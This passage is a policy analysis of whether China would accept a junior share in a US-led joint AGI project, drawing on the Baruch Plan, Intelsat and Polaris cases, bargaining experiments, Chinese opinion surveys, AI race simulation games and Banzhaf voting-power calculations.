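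Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Every country would first promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy any it had within three months. Inspection would come afterwards, and the veto would stay. According to OSTI's *International Control*, an official American history, he later rejected Baruch's proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

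The US asked the Soviets to give up their programme and admit inspectors before it destroyed its bombs, while the Soviets asked the US to destroy its bombs first. Neither could be sure that the other would then do its part, which is the commitment problem Fearon describes. Neither plan offered a way for the two countries to take small steps at the same time.

In December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none to approve a report that included Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

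#### Could any terms have worked?

Most of the historians cited here doubt it. Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had more than enough causes, including mistrust, quarrels over Europe and weak support for the plan in both capitals. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, who wrote *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, consider the obstacles to have been insurmountable, according to a Times Higher Education review of the book.

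Stalin had begun a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from late 1946 in which his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed permanent international inspection within the Security Council system. Stalin agreed, but the concession may have been for show, since a Soviet scientist had just warned that Moscow looked weak because it seemed to oppose all inspection. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building a bomb.

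James Chace was more hopeful, and thought in a 1996 essay, reprinted in Omnilogy's *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020), that successful cooperation might have averted the Cold War. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, had suggested in 1945 that the US approach the Soviets directly and seek a "covenant" with them and Britain. He and his assistant, John McCloy, believed that the US had no lasting atomic secret, only the practical knowledge of how to build a bomb. Their idea would have treated Moscow more as an equal than Baruch's plan did.

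American inflexibility gives this view some support. Carnegie Endowment (2005) argues that Truman and Baruch wouldn't compromise either, and quotes Baruch as saying that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it". According to Time's *The Inflexibles*, even Britain, Canada and the Netherlands disliked his approach. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for Congress, also criticises American negotiators for paying too little attention to what the Soviets needed, and lists this among the main features of the talks.

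The evidence about Stalin favors the pessimists but doesn't fully settle the question. In the same remark, Gromyko said Stalin understood that Truman wouldn't give up the bomb. Stalin's refusal may therefore have depended partly on what he expected the Americans to do, and nobody tested how he would have answered a more equal offer. Zaidi and Dafoe identify only a few changes that they think might have produced an agreement, and one is Soviet willingness to accept junior status. They mention one historian's speculation that this might have happened if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945. That offers little encouragement that China would accept junior status under its present leadership.

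The US also misjudged its lead. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets would need one or two decades to build a bomb. Two senior government science advisers had estimated in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. A government that expects to stay far ahead has little reason to offer good terms. American officials could make the same mistake about AI if they relied on the longest estimates of China's lag.

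The Soviets accepted the UN, where they had a veto, and rejected Baruch's plan, which had none, but they had larger objections to the plan than the missing veto. It would have ended their bomb programme and let in inspectors, while the US kept its bombs for years. The UN let them continue the programme and keep their borders closed. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto over punishments was probably worthless in practice, because if the plan broke down, the only real sanction would have been the threat of war.

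### Intelsat

Communications satellites were a less dangerous technology, and the US found many willing partners. In 1964 it formed Intelsat with Western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members paid for a share of the system and got satellite service, a return on their money and free access to the technical information. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system.

Votes depended on expected use of the system, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic and domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. Including the domestic calls helped the US because of places such as Hawaii. The US started with about 61% of the votes. New members could receive at most 17% in total, with every founder's share shrinking in proportion, so the US share could have fallen to 50.6%, just above the 50.5% it was guaranteed. Forethought gives the starting share as 60.1%,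 but 61% fits these rules better, because 60.1% could have fallen to 49.9%, below the guarantee.

The junior members could still block some decisions. On 14 kinds of important question, the US needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes, so it needed at least some European votes. For budgets, contracts, launches and the satellites themselves, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia had exactly 8.5% between them, so with their votes the US could then act without any European support. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

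The Europeans accepted because they had no good alternative. They considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised their technology wasn't good enough. The US also needed ground stations in Europe, since a satellite can't carry calls to France unless France has one.

Intelsat's 1964 terms were temporary, and the US had promised to negotiate permanent ones, which it expected to be less favourable to itself. Talks began in 1969, and the new agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American share at 40% however much the US used the system, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979, and made it easier for members to set up regional systems.

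Intelsat is the best evidence that the US can keep a promise to give up control. But that promise was fairly easy to keep, because losing votes in Intelsat didn't threaten American security and the armed forces had their own satellites. Forethought's plan includes a similar promise of new terms, but the US might have far more to lose by sharing control of AGI.

The Soviet Union could have joined Intelsat but stayed out. Soviet leaders had political reasons to avoid a system run by an American company, and the voting formula would have given them very little influence because their citizens made few international calls. They also had a good alternative in their own satellite program, which had launched the first satellite in 1957 and put communications satellites into orbit from 1965.

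In 1971 the Soviet Union formed a rival satellite network, Intersputnik, with eight communist allies. Each member had one vote, although the Soviet Union supplied the satellites. Intersputnik remained small, so the Soviets kept their independence but had a much less useful network. WAICO could give China a similar position, as the strongest member of an organisation that offers formal equality but not the best technology.

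China joined Intelsat in 1977, after the US had lost its majority. China had no communications satellite of its own until 1984, so membership gave it access to a system it couldn't yet build. Joining also let Beijing replace Taiwan as the representative of China, and it didn't require China to stop developing its own satellites. China was not an American ally, but relations had improved greatly since President Richard Nixon's visit in 1972, and both governments saw the Soviet Union as a threat.

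China's decision shows that it would accept a small vote in an American-designed organisation when the benefits were clear and the risks low. A joint AI project would offer larger benefits, but China would have to trust other members with a technology its security could depend on.

### Polaris missiles for Britain and France

By 1962 Britain had its own nuclear weapons but needed a better way to deliver them. It had cancelled its own long-range missile in 1960 and planned to buy Skybolt, an American missile launched from aircraft. Then the US cancelled Skybolt because it was expensive and kept failing tests, which left Britain without a replacement.

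Prime Minister Harold Macmillan met President John F. Kennedy at Nassau in the Bahamas that December and secured a better weapon. Britain could buy Polaris missiles, which submarines fire from underwater, and would build the submarines and nuclear warheads itself. In return, it would assign the force to NATO except when the British government decided that its "supreme national interests" were at stake.

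Britain alone would judge when that exception applied, and British crews would control the submarines. This protected Britain much better than the 1943 consent clause, which had depended on Americans asking for permission. Britain still needed American missiles, parts and technical help in the longer run, but it accepted this dependence because the US couldn't disarm it overnight. The US has continued to provide this support, and later sold Britain the more advanced Trident missile.

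Kennedy offered France missiles on similar terms, but President Charles de Gaulle turned him down at a press conference in January 1963. The offer was less useful to France, which had neither the submarines to carry Polaris nor warheads that would fit it. De Gaulle also objected in principle to placing French nuclear weapons in a force the US would dominate. American diplomats had hinted that they might discuss further help, so France could perhaps have bargained for more.

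France refused a junior role and built its own missiles and submarines at great expense. Its first missile submarine began patrols in early 1972, more than three years after Britain's. The political scientist Richard Ullman revealed in 1989 that the US had secretly helped the French nuclear programme since the 1970s, partly by telling French scientists whether their ideas were on the right track. A country with a serious programme can refuse a junior role and still get help later, when the leader has less to gain by withholding it.

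### Comparing the answers

| Offer | Power to block | Outside option | Relation to the US | Prospect of revision | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, atomic bomb, 1943 | Consent over use | Very weak during the war | Ally | No date set | Accepted |
| Soviet Union, UN, 1945 | Veto over the use of force | No similar organisation | Wartime ally | Needs Soviet consent | Accepted |
| Soviet Union, Baruch Plan, 1946 | None over punishment | Its own bomb programme | Rival | American bombs go last | Refused |
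| Western Europe, Intelsat, 1964 | Shared, on major questions | Weak | Allies | Promised from the start | Accepted |
| Soviet Union, Intelsat, 1964 | Very little | Its own satellites | Rival | Promised from the start | Refused |
| China, Intelsat, 1977 | Very little | No communications satellites | Improving | US majority already gone | Accepted |
| Britain, Polaris, 1962 | Its own submarines and warheads | Bombs, but no modern missile | Ally | Could withdraw the force from NATO in a crisis | Accepted |
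| France, Polaris, 1963 | Similar on paper | Its own bomb and missile programmes | Ally | Perhaps, through more talks | Refused |

The strength of each country's alternatives best fits its answer. Countries that badly needed what the US was offering accepted, and those with a workable alternative refused. But it is easy to judge an alternative as strong after learning that a country chose it. In 1962 Britain had more nuclear weapons than France and longer experience of building them, yet Britain accepted the US offer of Polaris missiles and France didn't. After the US forced both countries to abandon their invasion of Egypt in the Suez crisis of 1956, Britain had decided to stay close to Washington and France had decided to depend on it less.

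A formal veto seems to matter most when a country's survival is at stake. The Europeans and China joined Intelsat without one, but the Soviet Union wouldn't give up its veto over the use of force. Britain's experience suggests that the form of the protection also matters. Britain held its right of consent over the bomb for less than five years, but it has controlled its own submarines since the 1960s.

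Renegotiation can help either side. Intelsat's members had a written promise of new talks and were getting better at building satellites, so the new terms favoured them. Britain had no such promise and had handed over most of what it knew, so by 1948 the US could buy out its remaining rights. If a junior member of an AI project had closed its own programme, it would probably be closer to Britain's position when talks began.

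Alliance with the US is the hardest factor to separate from the others. Four of the five acceptances came from countries that were then US allies, and the exception was China's entry to Intelsat. Allies had less reason to fear that the US would turn the technology against them, and they already depended on the US for their defence. China, by contrast, is a rival with its own programme, as the Soviet Union was in 1946.

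Agreement could be easier now because nobody has AGI yet. The US already had atomic bombs when Baruch made his offer, so the Soviets would have disarmed while their rival was still armed. A joint project that started before anyone had AGI could give its members a share of control from the beginning. But the Quebec Agreement was also signed before the bomb worked, and Britain lost its place soon after it did.

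## Experiments, surveys and simulation games on refusing unequal deals

Historical cases differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate what made a state refuse, but an experimenter can change one term of an offer and keep everything else the same. Many people reject deals that beat their alternative, which they would not do if they cared only about their own gains, as the basic bargaining model assumes.

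### The ultimatum game

In *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982), one player proposed how to divide a small sum of up to 10 German marks. The other player could accept the division, or reject it and leave both with nothing. A responder who wanted only money would accept one pfennig, and a proposer who expected this would offer no more.

Falk's *Experimental and behavioral economics*, a set of lecture slides, gives the results for 21 pairs of players. The average offer was 37%, and seven proposers offered half. When the players returned a week later, the average offer fell to 32% and responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

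Later experiments found much the same. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers. Responders' behavior varied by region, but standard measures of national culture explained almost none of the variation. This is a reason to doubt simple claims that Chinese culture makes unequal terms unacceptable. *Why People Reject Advantageous Offers* (2004) describes an experiment in China in which some people rejected offers of more than half.

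Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a simple model of this behaviour in 1999. A responder who gets a fraction x of the money is behind the proposer by 1 − 2x. If each unit of disadvantage costs the responder α units of satisfaction, it accepts only when:

x > α / (1 + 2α)

The responder rejects any offer below 25% of the sum when α is 0.5, and any offer below a third when α is 1. The formula doesn't include the size of the sum, so the model predicts that people will reject 20% of a fortune as readily as 20% of ten marks.

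#### Higher stakes

That prediction fails when the sums are very large. For *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues ran the game in villages in northeast India with stakes from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or about $0.41 to $410, the largest being roughly a year's income. They designed the game to produce many low offers, which would otherwise have been too rare to study. At the highest stakes, responders rejected only one offer in 24. The true rejection rate could be as high as about 21% given so small a sample, but rejections clearly became rarer as the stakes rose. Cameron had already found, in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* (1999), that Indonesian responders became more willing to accept a given percentage when the stakes reached three times their monthly spending.

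Proposers don't seem to take advantage of this. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019) combined 31 studies with 3,233 participants in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* and found that raising the stakes changed ultimatum offers by only 0.02 standard deviations. One explanation is that proposers also have more to lose from a rejection.

The stakes for China would be far higher than a year's income, so the Indian result suggests it wouldn't refuse a good deal just to punish Washington for keeping the larger share. But a villager who refused got nothing, while China would still have its own AI programme if it refused.

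#### When refusing leaves something

Marc Knez and Colin Camerer tested this difference in 1995. Proposers divided $10 with responders who would get $2 or $4 if they refused, and the proposers had a fallback payment too. Responders rejected about half of the offers, far more than in the ordinary game, and the disagreements continued over five rounds. Each side seemed to choose the definition of fairness that favoured it. One could argue for splitting the whole $10 equally, and the other for splitting only what remained after subtracting the fallback payments.

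The same dispute could arise in the earlier bargaining example, where the laggard could get 29.6 points alone and a joint project worth 100 created 12 extra points to divide. Responders in ordinary ultimatum games tend to see offers below 20% to 30% as unfair. If the laggard applied that standard to the 12 extra points, its minimum would rise only to between 32 and 33.2, and splitting those points equally would give it 35.6. If it insisted on half of the whole 100, no deal would be possible, because the leader would concede at most 41.6. Whether the negotiators describe themselves as dividing the 12 points or the whole 100 could therefore matter more than how much either side dislikes inequality.

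Sally Blount found in 1995 that responders accept smaller amounts when a random device makes the proposal than when it comes from someone who benefits from it. A formula based on investment or computing power might likewise make China more willing to accept a junior role, provided that China didn't think Washington had picked the formula for its result. Intelsat's formula, based on telephone traffic, did not persuade the Soviet Union to join.

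### Fairness and status in international disputes

*Fair is Fair* (Kertzer and Rathbun, 2014) studied a bargaining game in which the proposer began as the weaker player but became the stronger one if the other player accepted the first offer and the game continued. Before playing, participants made nine choices about dividing points with a stranger. Those who mostly chose equal divisions were classed as "prosocial", and those who mostly maximised their own points or their lead over the stranger as "proself".

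When they were weak in the first half of the matches, proself players offered an average of 5.46 points and prosocial players offered 5.75. Once they became strong, proself players cut their offers by an average of 4.1 points and prosocial players by 3.6. The difference between the two groups was at the edge of statistical significance. A player who accepted a generous first offer could expect a much worse one once their partner became strong, even if that partner was prosocial. This is direct evidence of the behaviour a junior member would fear if the US became much stronger after AGI.

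Across 1,443 first-round offers, the recipient's identity also accounted for about 39% of the variation in whether bargaining failed. The odds of failure were about a third lower when the recipient was prosocial. *Fair is Fair* pairs the game with archival research on British, French and German diplomacy between the world wars, and argues that leaders differ in similar ways. If so, a forecast for China depends partly on who is in charge when the offer comes.

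#### Half of the Arctic

For *A Preference for War* (2016), Gottfried and Trager surveyed 2,500 American adults in 2012 about a dispute with Russia over a resource-rich part of the Arctic. Each person read one of 26 versions of the dispute. In most versions, the two countries reached a peaceful agreement that gave the US anywhere from none to all of the territory. In the others, they fought and one side took all of it. Respondents then said whether they approved of the president's handling of the dispute.

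Approval rose from 29% when the US got nothing to 80% when it got half, then fell to 66% as the American share increased further. The rise was much larger between shares of 30% and 50% than between nothing and 30%. A president who wanted to be popular might therefore prefer an even chance of half or nothing, which would average 54.5% approval, to a guaranteed quarter. If Chinese leaders face similar reactions at home, they could prefer racing for equality to accepting a safe minority share.

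In half the versions, the Russian leader threatened to settle the matter on the battlefield. The threat lowered approval of agreements that gave the US less than half, and raised approval of a successful war by 18 percentage points. An American president who presented a joint AI project as an ultimatum could have a similar effect on the Chinese public.

Neither country had a better claim to the Arctic in this story, so half was the obvious fair share. AI is different because American companies built most of the leading models. Brutger and Rathbun (2020), in *Fair Play?*, found that Americans judge trade deals both by equality and by equity (whether each side's benefits match its contribution). Washington could use equity to justify a larger share of a joint project, and Beijing could reply that giving up its own programme is also a contribution. China already makes this type of argument elsewhere,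 and *What's Fair in International Politics?* (2020) mentions China's objections to bearing disproportionate economic costs to protect the environment.

#### Fear of losing status

A government might keep racing because joining would look like a defeat. *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (Renshon 2015) tested whether fear of losing status makes people persist with a failing effort. The participants were 77 senior officials and military officers on a Harvard course and 64 people from the Boston area with similar backgrounds. Some wrote about a work situation in which they might lose status, while others wrote about gaining it or about an ordinary day.

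Everyone then played a game about fighting for an island. They started with half the island and $10, in the form of 100 soldiers worth 10 cents each. They could stop at any time and keep the remaining money, or spend soldiers for a chance at the whole island and a $200 prize. Renshon set up the game so that players always lost ground, and measured how much they wasted before giving up.

People who wrote about losing status spent slightly more on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The effect depended on how much authority they had at work. Those with little spent more than average, while those with a lot spent less. Humiliation might therefore make a Chinese leadership that felt weak more eager to continue an expensive race, while a confident leadership could be calmer about rank. That is a large extrapolation from a game that 141 people played in a Harvard laboratory,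 though, and none of them had to accept a junior position.

### Would the Chinese public punish a concession?

Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections, but they pay attention to public anger. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two survey experiments in China about territorial and maritime disputes. Respondents disapproved more when the government did nothing after explicitly threatening force. But they approved of vague threats that came to nothing, and they supported restraint more when the government said it would lead to success later. Beijing could use that argument to present a junior role as a temporary step.

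In experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, Li and Chen (2018) found substantial disapproval of the government when it made empty threats or broke commitments. Respondents worried about China's international reputation. Accepting a junior role could draw similar disapproval because Xi has publicly committed China to equality in AI governance, although a general principle is easier to reinterpret than a threat to use force on a particular day.

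The government also has ways to make a concession more acceptable. Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, asked Chinese respondents about an imagined conflict with Japan. Public opposition to backing down was weaker when leaders threatened economic sanctions instead, appealed to China's identity as a peaceful country, stressed the economic cost of war, or accepted mediation by the United Nations. American military threats risked making the public more hostile. The survey dates from 2015, before the trade war and the chip controls, so the reaction to American pressure might be stronger today.

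These results suggest that Beijing would find it easier to defend a joint project the UN had proposed than one it joined after an American trade ban. But all three studies concern territory or military crises, which Chinese citizens know much more about than voting rules in an AI laboratory.

**Censorship makes the answers harder to interpret.** In a 2024 study by Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick, more than 90% of Chinese citizens expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly. The researchers also used a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Half the respondents get an extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agree with it. Measured this way, support was between 50% and 70%.

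Comparing randomly chosen groups removes some of this bias, because both groups have the same reasons to be careful. The comparison doesn't help if one group's version of the question is more sensitive than the other's. A respondent may feel safe criticising a concession to Japan in general, but not one that the survey says Xi has approved.

### Opinion on AI and on working with the US

Surveys of Chinese opinion on AI mostly cover its benefits, its risks and how the government should regulate it. In April 2023 the Center for Long-term AI, a Beijing research group, asked 566 people in China about an international open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models. More than 90% wanted an ethics and safety framework for every large model in use. Support for safety rules is weak evidence about whether people would let a foreign government help enforce them, and the survey is now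 more than three years old.

In a closer comparison, from trade, Schweinberger surveyed 4,181 people in the US and China about the accusation that China breaks its trade promises. The survey found that this kind of language affected attitudes to trade cooperation in both countries. The same accusation would be likely in any dispute over a joint AI project, where each side would depend on promises that are hard to check.

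Most evidence of Chinese experts' views comes from essays and joint statements, not surveys. These show what some experts are willing to sign, but not how many others agree or which terms would change their minds.

### Simulation games

Researchers in Britain and the US developed Intelligence Rising, the best documented simulation game about AI. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading technology companies, and respond to events over several rounds. They divide limited resources between research, safety, security and other goals, and can negotiate with one another. The organisers decide the effects of their choices.

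*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, describes 43 of these games, which they organised over four years. Races in the games were destabilising, and players often made international agreements to reduce the danger. Those agreements then came under strain, partly because teams could steal technology through cyberattacks. This supports the idea that people in these roles see the value of a deal but struggle to trust one.

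The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, held about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Players take roles such as the US president, the Chinese leadership, a leading company and the AI systems themselves. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, from 2025, players act as senior American officials. This format is useful for studying decisions in Washington, but the organisers determine China's response based on what they think it would be.

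None of these groups has published how often China received an offer to join a shared project, what share it was offered, or how it replied. They also did not vary the terms at random, so a game might have ended in cooperation for other reasons, such as the players knowing each other, the organisers stressing the risk of disaster, or the session having to end at a set time.

The people who play China in simulation games are probably mostly Western researchers or policy staff, who may know China's public positions but not how its leaders weigh them. They also don't risk losing power by accepting a humiliating deal. If they expect Beijing to be proud and suspicious, they will play it that way, and the result will seem to confirm their expectation.

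### A study that would ask the question directly

No published study has put a junior place in a joint AI project to Chinese officials or experts. One practical design would show each participant several possible offers and ask whether China should accept each one. The researchers would choose the terms at random, for example from these:

| Term | Versions |
|---|---|
| China's votes | 20%, 35% or 50% |
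| Weights | None, or a part that the project can't operate without |
| Large training runs in China | Banned, or allowed under inspection |
| Who proposes the project | The US, or the United Nations |
| American lead | Three months, or 12 months |

Because the terms vary independently, the researchers could separate the effect of a larger vote from the effect of keeping a national programme. If 300 experts each judged six offers, the 1,800 answers would be enough to measure the effect of a term with two versions to within about five percentage points. The real margin would be somewhat wider, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

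A Chinese institution would have to run the survey or help run it, and participants would need to trust that their answers were anonymous. Serving officials would probably repeat the government's position, so retired officials, policy advisers and engineers from AI companies would be more useful to survey. The unofficial talks between Tsinghua and Brookings already bring some of these people together with Americans.

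The same researchers could ask American experts to predict the Chinese answers. Badly wrong predictions would be a reason to distrust the simulation games in which Americans play China, and perhaps also the assumptions behind the offers Washington is willing to make.

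## What voting shares and guarantees would be worth to China

The value to China of 20% or 35% of the votes would depend on the voting rule. *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund* (Leech 2002) gives the example of Luxembourg, which had one vote in the council of the European Economic Community that could never change a result until 1973. China could be in a similar position in a joint AI project. Even if its votes could change decisions, China could still lose everything if the US ignored those decisions, so it would want some protection that doesn't depend on votes.

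### Counting decisive votes

The Banzhaf index, which the lawyer John Banzhaf proposed in 1965, measures each member's share of the voting power. A member's count is the number of possible combinations of the other members' votes in which a proposal passes with the member's vote and fails without it. The member's share is that count divided by the sum of all members' counts.

Suppose three members have 50%, 49% and 1% of the votes, and a proposal needs more than half to pass. The largest member needs the support of either of the others, so its vote decides the outcome in three of the four ways the other two can vote. Each smaller member's vote decides the outcome in only one case, when the largest member votes yes and the other smaller member votes no. The member with 49% therefore has no more voting power than the member with 1%.

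The same can happen in Forethought's plan for an Intelsat for AGI. Assume China buys all of the 23% on sale, which is generous because other countries and companies can buy it too. The US has 52%, the eight lesser founders have 1.875% each, and the 10% reserved for countries in good standing votes as one bloc. That makes 11 voters, so each faces 1,024 possible combinations of votes from the other ten.

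Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, which the US has by itself. It is decisive in all 1,024 combinations and China in none.

Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. Nothing can pass without the US, because the others have only 48% between them. If the US votes yes, it needs at least five lesser founders to meet the rule on consent, and the result then depends on the bloc:

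- If the bloc votes yes, the proposal has at least 71.4% and passes without China.
- If the bloc votes no and all eight lesser founders vote yes, the proposal has 67% and again passes without China.
- If the bloc votes no and five, six or seven lesser founders vote yes, the proposal has between 61.4% and 65.1%. It passes only if China votes yes.

There are 56 ways to choose five of the eight lesser founders, 28 ways to choose six and eight ways to choose seven. China is therefore decisive in 92 combinations, or about 9%. The bloc is also decisive in 92, because its 10% makes up the same shortfall when China votes no.

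A lesser founder is decisive in 106 combinations. In 105 of them, China, the bloc or both support an American proposal, as do exactly four of the other seven lesser founders, so the proposal needs one more lesser founder to pass. In the remaining combination, China and the bloc both vote no, and the US needs all eight lesser founders. The US is decisive in 280 combinations, which is every combination that passes when it votes yes.

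China's 23% voting share gives it less power over major decisions than New Zealand gets from a share of under 2%. The US holds 21% of the total power over these decisions, each lesser founder holds 8.1%, and China and the bloc hold 7% each. The table shows how these figures change with the voting rule.

| Rule | US | China | 10% bloc | Each lesser founder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions | 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
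| Major decisions, main text | 280 | 92 | 92 | 106 |
| Major decisions, draft treaty | 732 | 292 | 218 | 22 |
| 80% of votes and six founders | 186 | 186 | 0 | 70 |

#### Small changes in the wording

The draft treaty does not require the founders to consent separately, and this more than triples China's count. The US and China would together hold 75% of the vote, enough to pass any major decision even if everyone else objected. A Chinese negotiator should prefer the draft treaty to the main text, while Canada or Japan should prefer the main text.

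China's power over major decisions also depends on how the treaty treats the reserved 10%. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, so countries outside the project might receive profits from this equity but no votes. If the 10% is then excluded from the total, the US and any five lesser founders have 68% of what remains. Every proposal with the founders' consent would therefore pass, and China would have no power over major decisions. If the 10% stays in the total but nobody votes with it, China is decisive in 92 of 512 combinations, almost as many as the US, which is decisive in 94.

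The draft treaty treats amendments as major decisions. Since the founders have just over two thirds of the votes, they could rewrite the terms after China joined, including any protection that existed only in writing.

#### Allies don't vote at random

The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but governments are more likely to support their allies. Suppose each lesser founder supports an American proposal 90% of the time, independently of the others, while China and the bloc each support half. Under the main text, China would then decide 28% of American proposals and a lesser founder about 14%, because the founders as a group would rarely withhold consent, but one or two allies would often dissent.

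If the allies supported the US 99% of the time, China would decide only about 4% of votes and a lesser founder 23%. If they always supported it, China would never decide a vote. The more basic problem is that China's vote matters only when the allies disagree with the US, and this is more certain than China's ranking below New Zealand.

### When 23% becomes a veto

With 23% of the votes, China can't block a two-thirds decision alone. The others have 77%, so any threshold above that would give China a veto. At an 80% threshold, with the founders' consent still required, China and the US are each decisive in 186 combinations of voters. If China could buy only 15% of the votes, it would need a threshold above 85% to have a veto.

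Washington might find a higher voting threshold easier to accept than a larger Chinese share, because the US could keep 52% of the equity and profits. Discussing the IMF, Petróczy (2025) argues in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* that vote shares usually follow from contributions or earlier agreements and are hard to change, while the threshold is easier to adjust.

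The drawback of a higher threshold is that fewer proposals pass. In Forethought's plan, 280 of the 2,048 possible combinations of the 11 votes (14%) would pass a major decision. At an 80% threshold, only 186 (9%) would. Petróczy found the same pattern in the IMF, where 26% of combinations could pass a decision at a threshold of 58%, but only 20% at 60%. In 1943, when the Americans wanted high thresholds in the IMF to protect their own veto, the economist John Maynard Keynes warned them that groups of smaller countries could use the same thresholds to block American proposals.

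The Banzhaf index doesn't measure the value of a veto very well. Petróczy calculates that when an IMF decision needs 85% of the votes, the US, Japan, China and Germany each have 2.91% of the power by this index, although only the US can block a decision alone. Almost every large member has to agree before anything passes at that threshold, so the index barely distinguishes a certain veto from a probable one.

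Leech therefore also uses the sociologist James Coleman's measures, which separate the power to prevent decisions from the power to initiate them. Under the arrangement in Forethought's main text, China could block 33% of the vote combinations that would otherwise pass by voting no, and could pass 5% of those that would otherwise fail by voting yes. With an 80% threshold, these figures rise to 100% and 10%, so China could stop any major decision but would still find it hard to get one adopted.

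A veto lets China keep whatever arrangement applies when no decision passes. That would help if the US wanted to deploy a model China thought unsafe. It would not help if a ban on Chinese training runs stayed in force until members voted to lift it, because the US could block that vote. China would do better with a ban that expired each year unless members renewed it, but it could veto the renewal only if the limit on training became a major decision.

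A joint project might rarely hold formal votes. The IMF avoids them and looks for consensus, but Leech argues that voting strength still shapes the bargaining, because every member knows what would happen if the talks failed. A Chinese veto could therefore influence decisions without China using it.

### An equal laboratory

Some proposals would give China a larger role or ask less of it. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib suggest that the two countries be equals. They would merge a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI with DeepSeek. Both governments would put their AI investments into the merged laboratory, which would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, each suited to its country's politics and values.

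Goldstein and Salib argue that because software costs almost nothing to copy, a leader could end the race by giving its best model to the laggard, but the laggard would suspect the leader of hiding an even better one. If both countries instead get their models from the best laboratory in the world, neither has to trust the other's claim that it isn't hiding a better model. Goldstein and Salib prefer this to a mutual ban because a ban would also give up AI's benefits for medicine, science and the economy.

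The same model is worth much less to the country with fewer chips to run it, so Goldstein and Salib also want the two countries to split inference compute roughly equally. This would probably be Washington's largest concession. By the Federal Reserve figures mentioned earlier, splitting all of the two countries' high-end AI compute equally would cut the American share from about 74% to 44%.

In the earlier bargaining example, the leader would concede at most 41.6 of the 100 points, so it would refuse an equal split. It would accept one only if it put the chance of the race ending in disaster above about 32%, rather than the 20% assumed in the example. While the US believes it is well ahead, equal terms are the hardest for it to offer, even though China might accept them most easily.

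The proposal also leaves out much of what would make the partners equal in practice. Goldstein and Salib don't explain how the laboratory would settle disagreements, where its training computers would be, or who would hold the weights. If all the training took place in Texas, China would need American permission to enter the building even though it owned half the laboratory. The laboratory would also have to stay ahead of every other developer, because a secret national project that overtook it would bring back the suspicion the laboratory was meant to remove.

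### Buying shares in AI companies

China could also take a stake in American AI without joining a new intergovernmental organisation. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), proposes that one or more ordinary companies develop AGI and that people and governments worldwide buy their shares. Rivals of the US could invest too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Bostrom thinks this could start much sooner than a treaty organisation because it uses existing companies and laws.

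A fifth of the shares might bring very few votes. Bostrom's illustration has three classes of shares, with one, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. The two higher classes might go only to founders or to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Suppose a company has 99 shares of the lowest class and one of the highest. If China bought 20 shares of the lowest class, it would get a fifth of the profits but only 20 of the 1,099 votes, or 1.8%.

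Bostrom argues that property rights could protect foreign investors better than a treaty would. Congress can override a treaty with a later law, but the US Constitution requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue in American courts. He admits that Washington can freeze foreign assets in a national security crisis. American regulators can also restrict a foreign investor's votes and access to information.

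Even if China won compensation for a broken guarantee, it might not be much comfort. Bostrom mentions an 1868 treaty that guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux. The US army seized the land after prospectors found gold there. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million, but they have refused the money because they want the land. China could similarly win a lawsuit over its shares long after the US had used AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

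Bostrom doesn't expect share ownership to make China give up its own AI programme at present. He thinks owning shares might make the programme less urgent, and could persuade China to give it up if the danger of racing became overwhelmingly clear. China's leaders might also be more willing to close a national programme for an intergovernmental project than for an American company, because the project would look more legitimate and wouldn't pay most of its taxes to Washington. Investing would give China a very junior role but require it to give up very little.

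### Guarantees against betrayal

Votes and shares depend on the US continuing to obey the rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* distinguishes two kinds of protection that a trailing state might want. A sovereignty guarantee is a promise that the leading state's AI won't threaten the other state's security, for example by making its nuclear weapons useless. A balance of power guarantee prevents the leading state from getting too far ahead.

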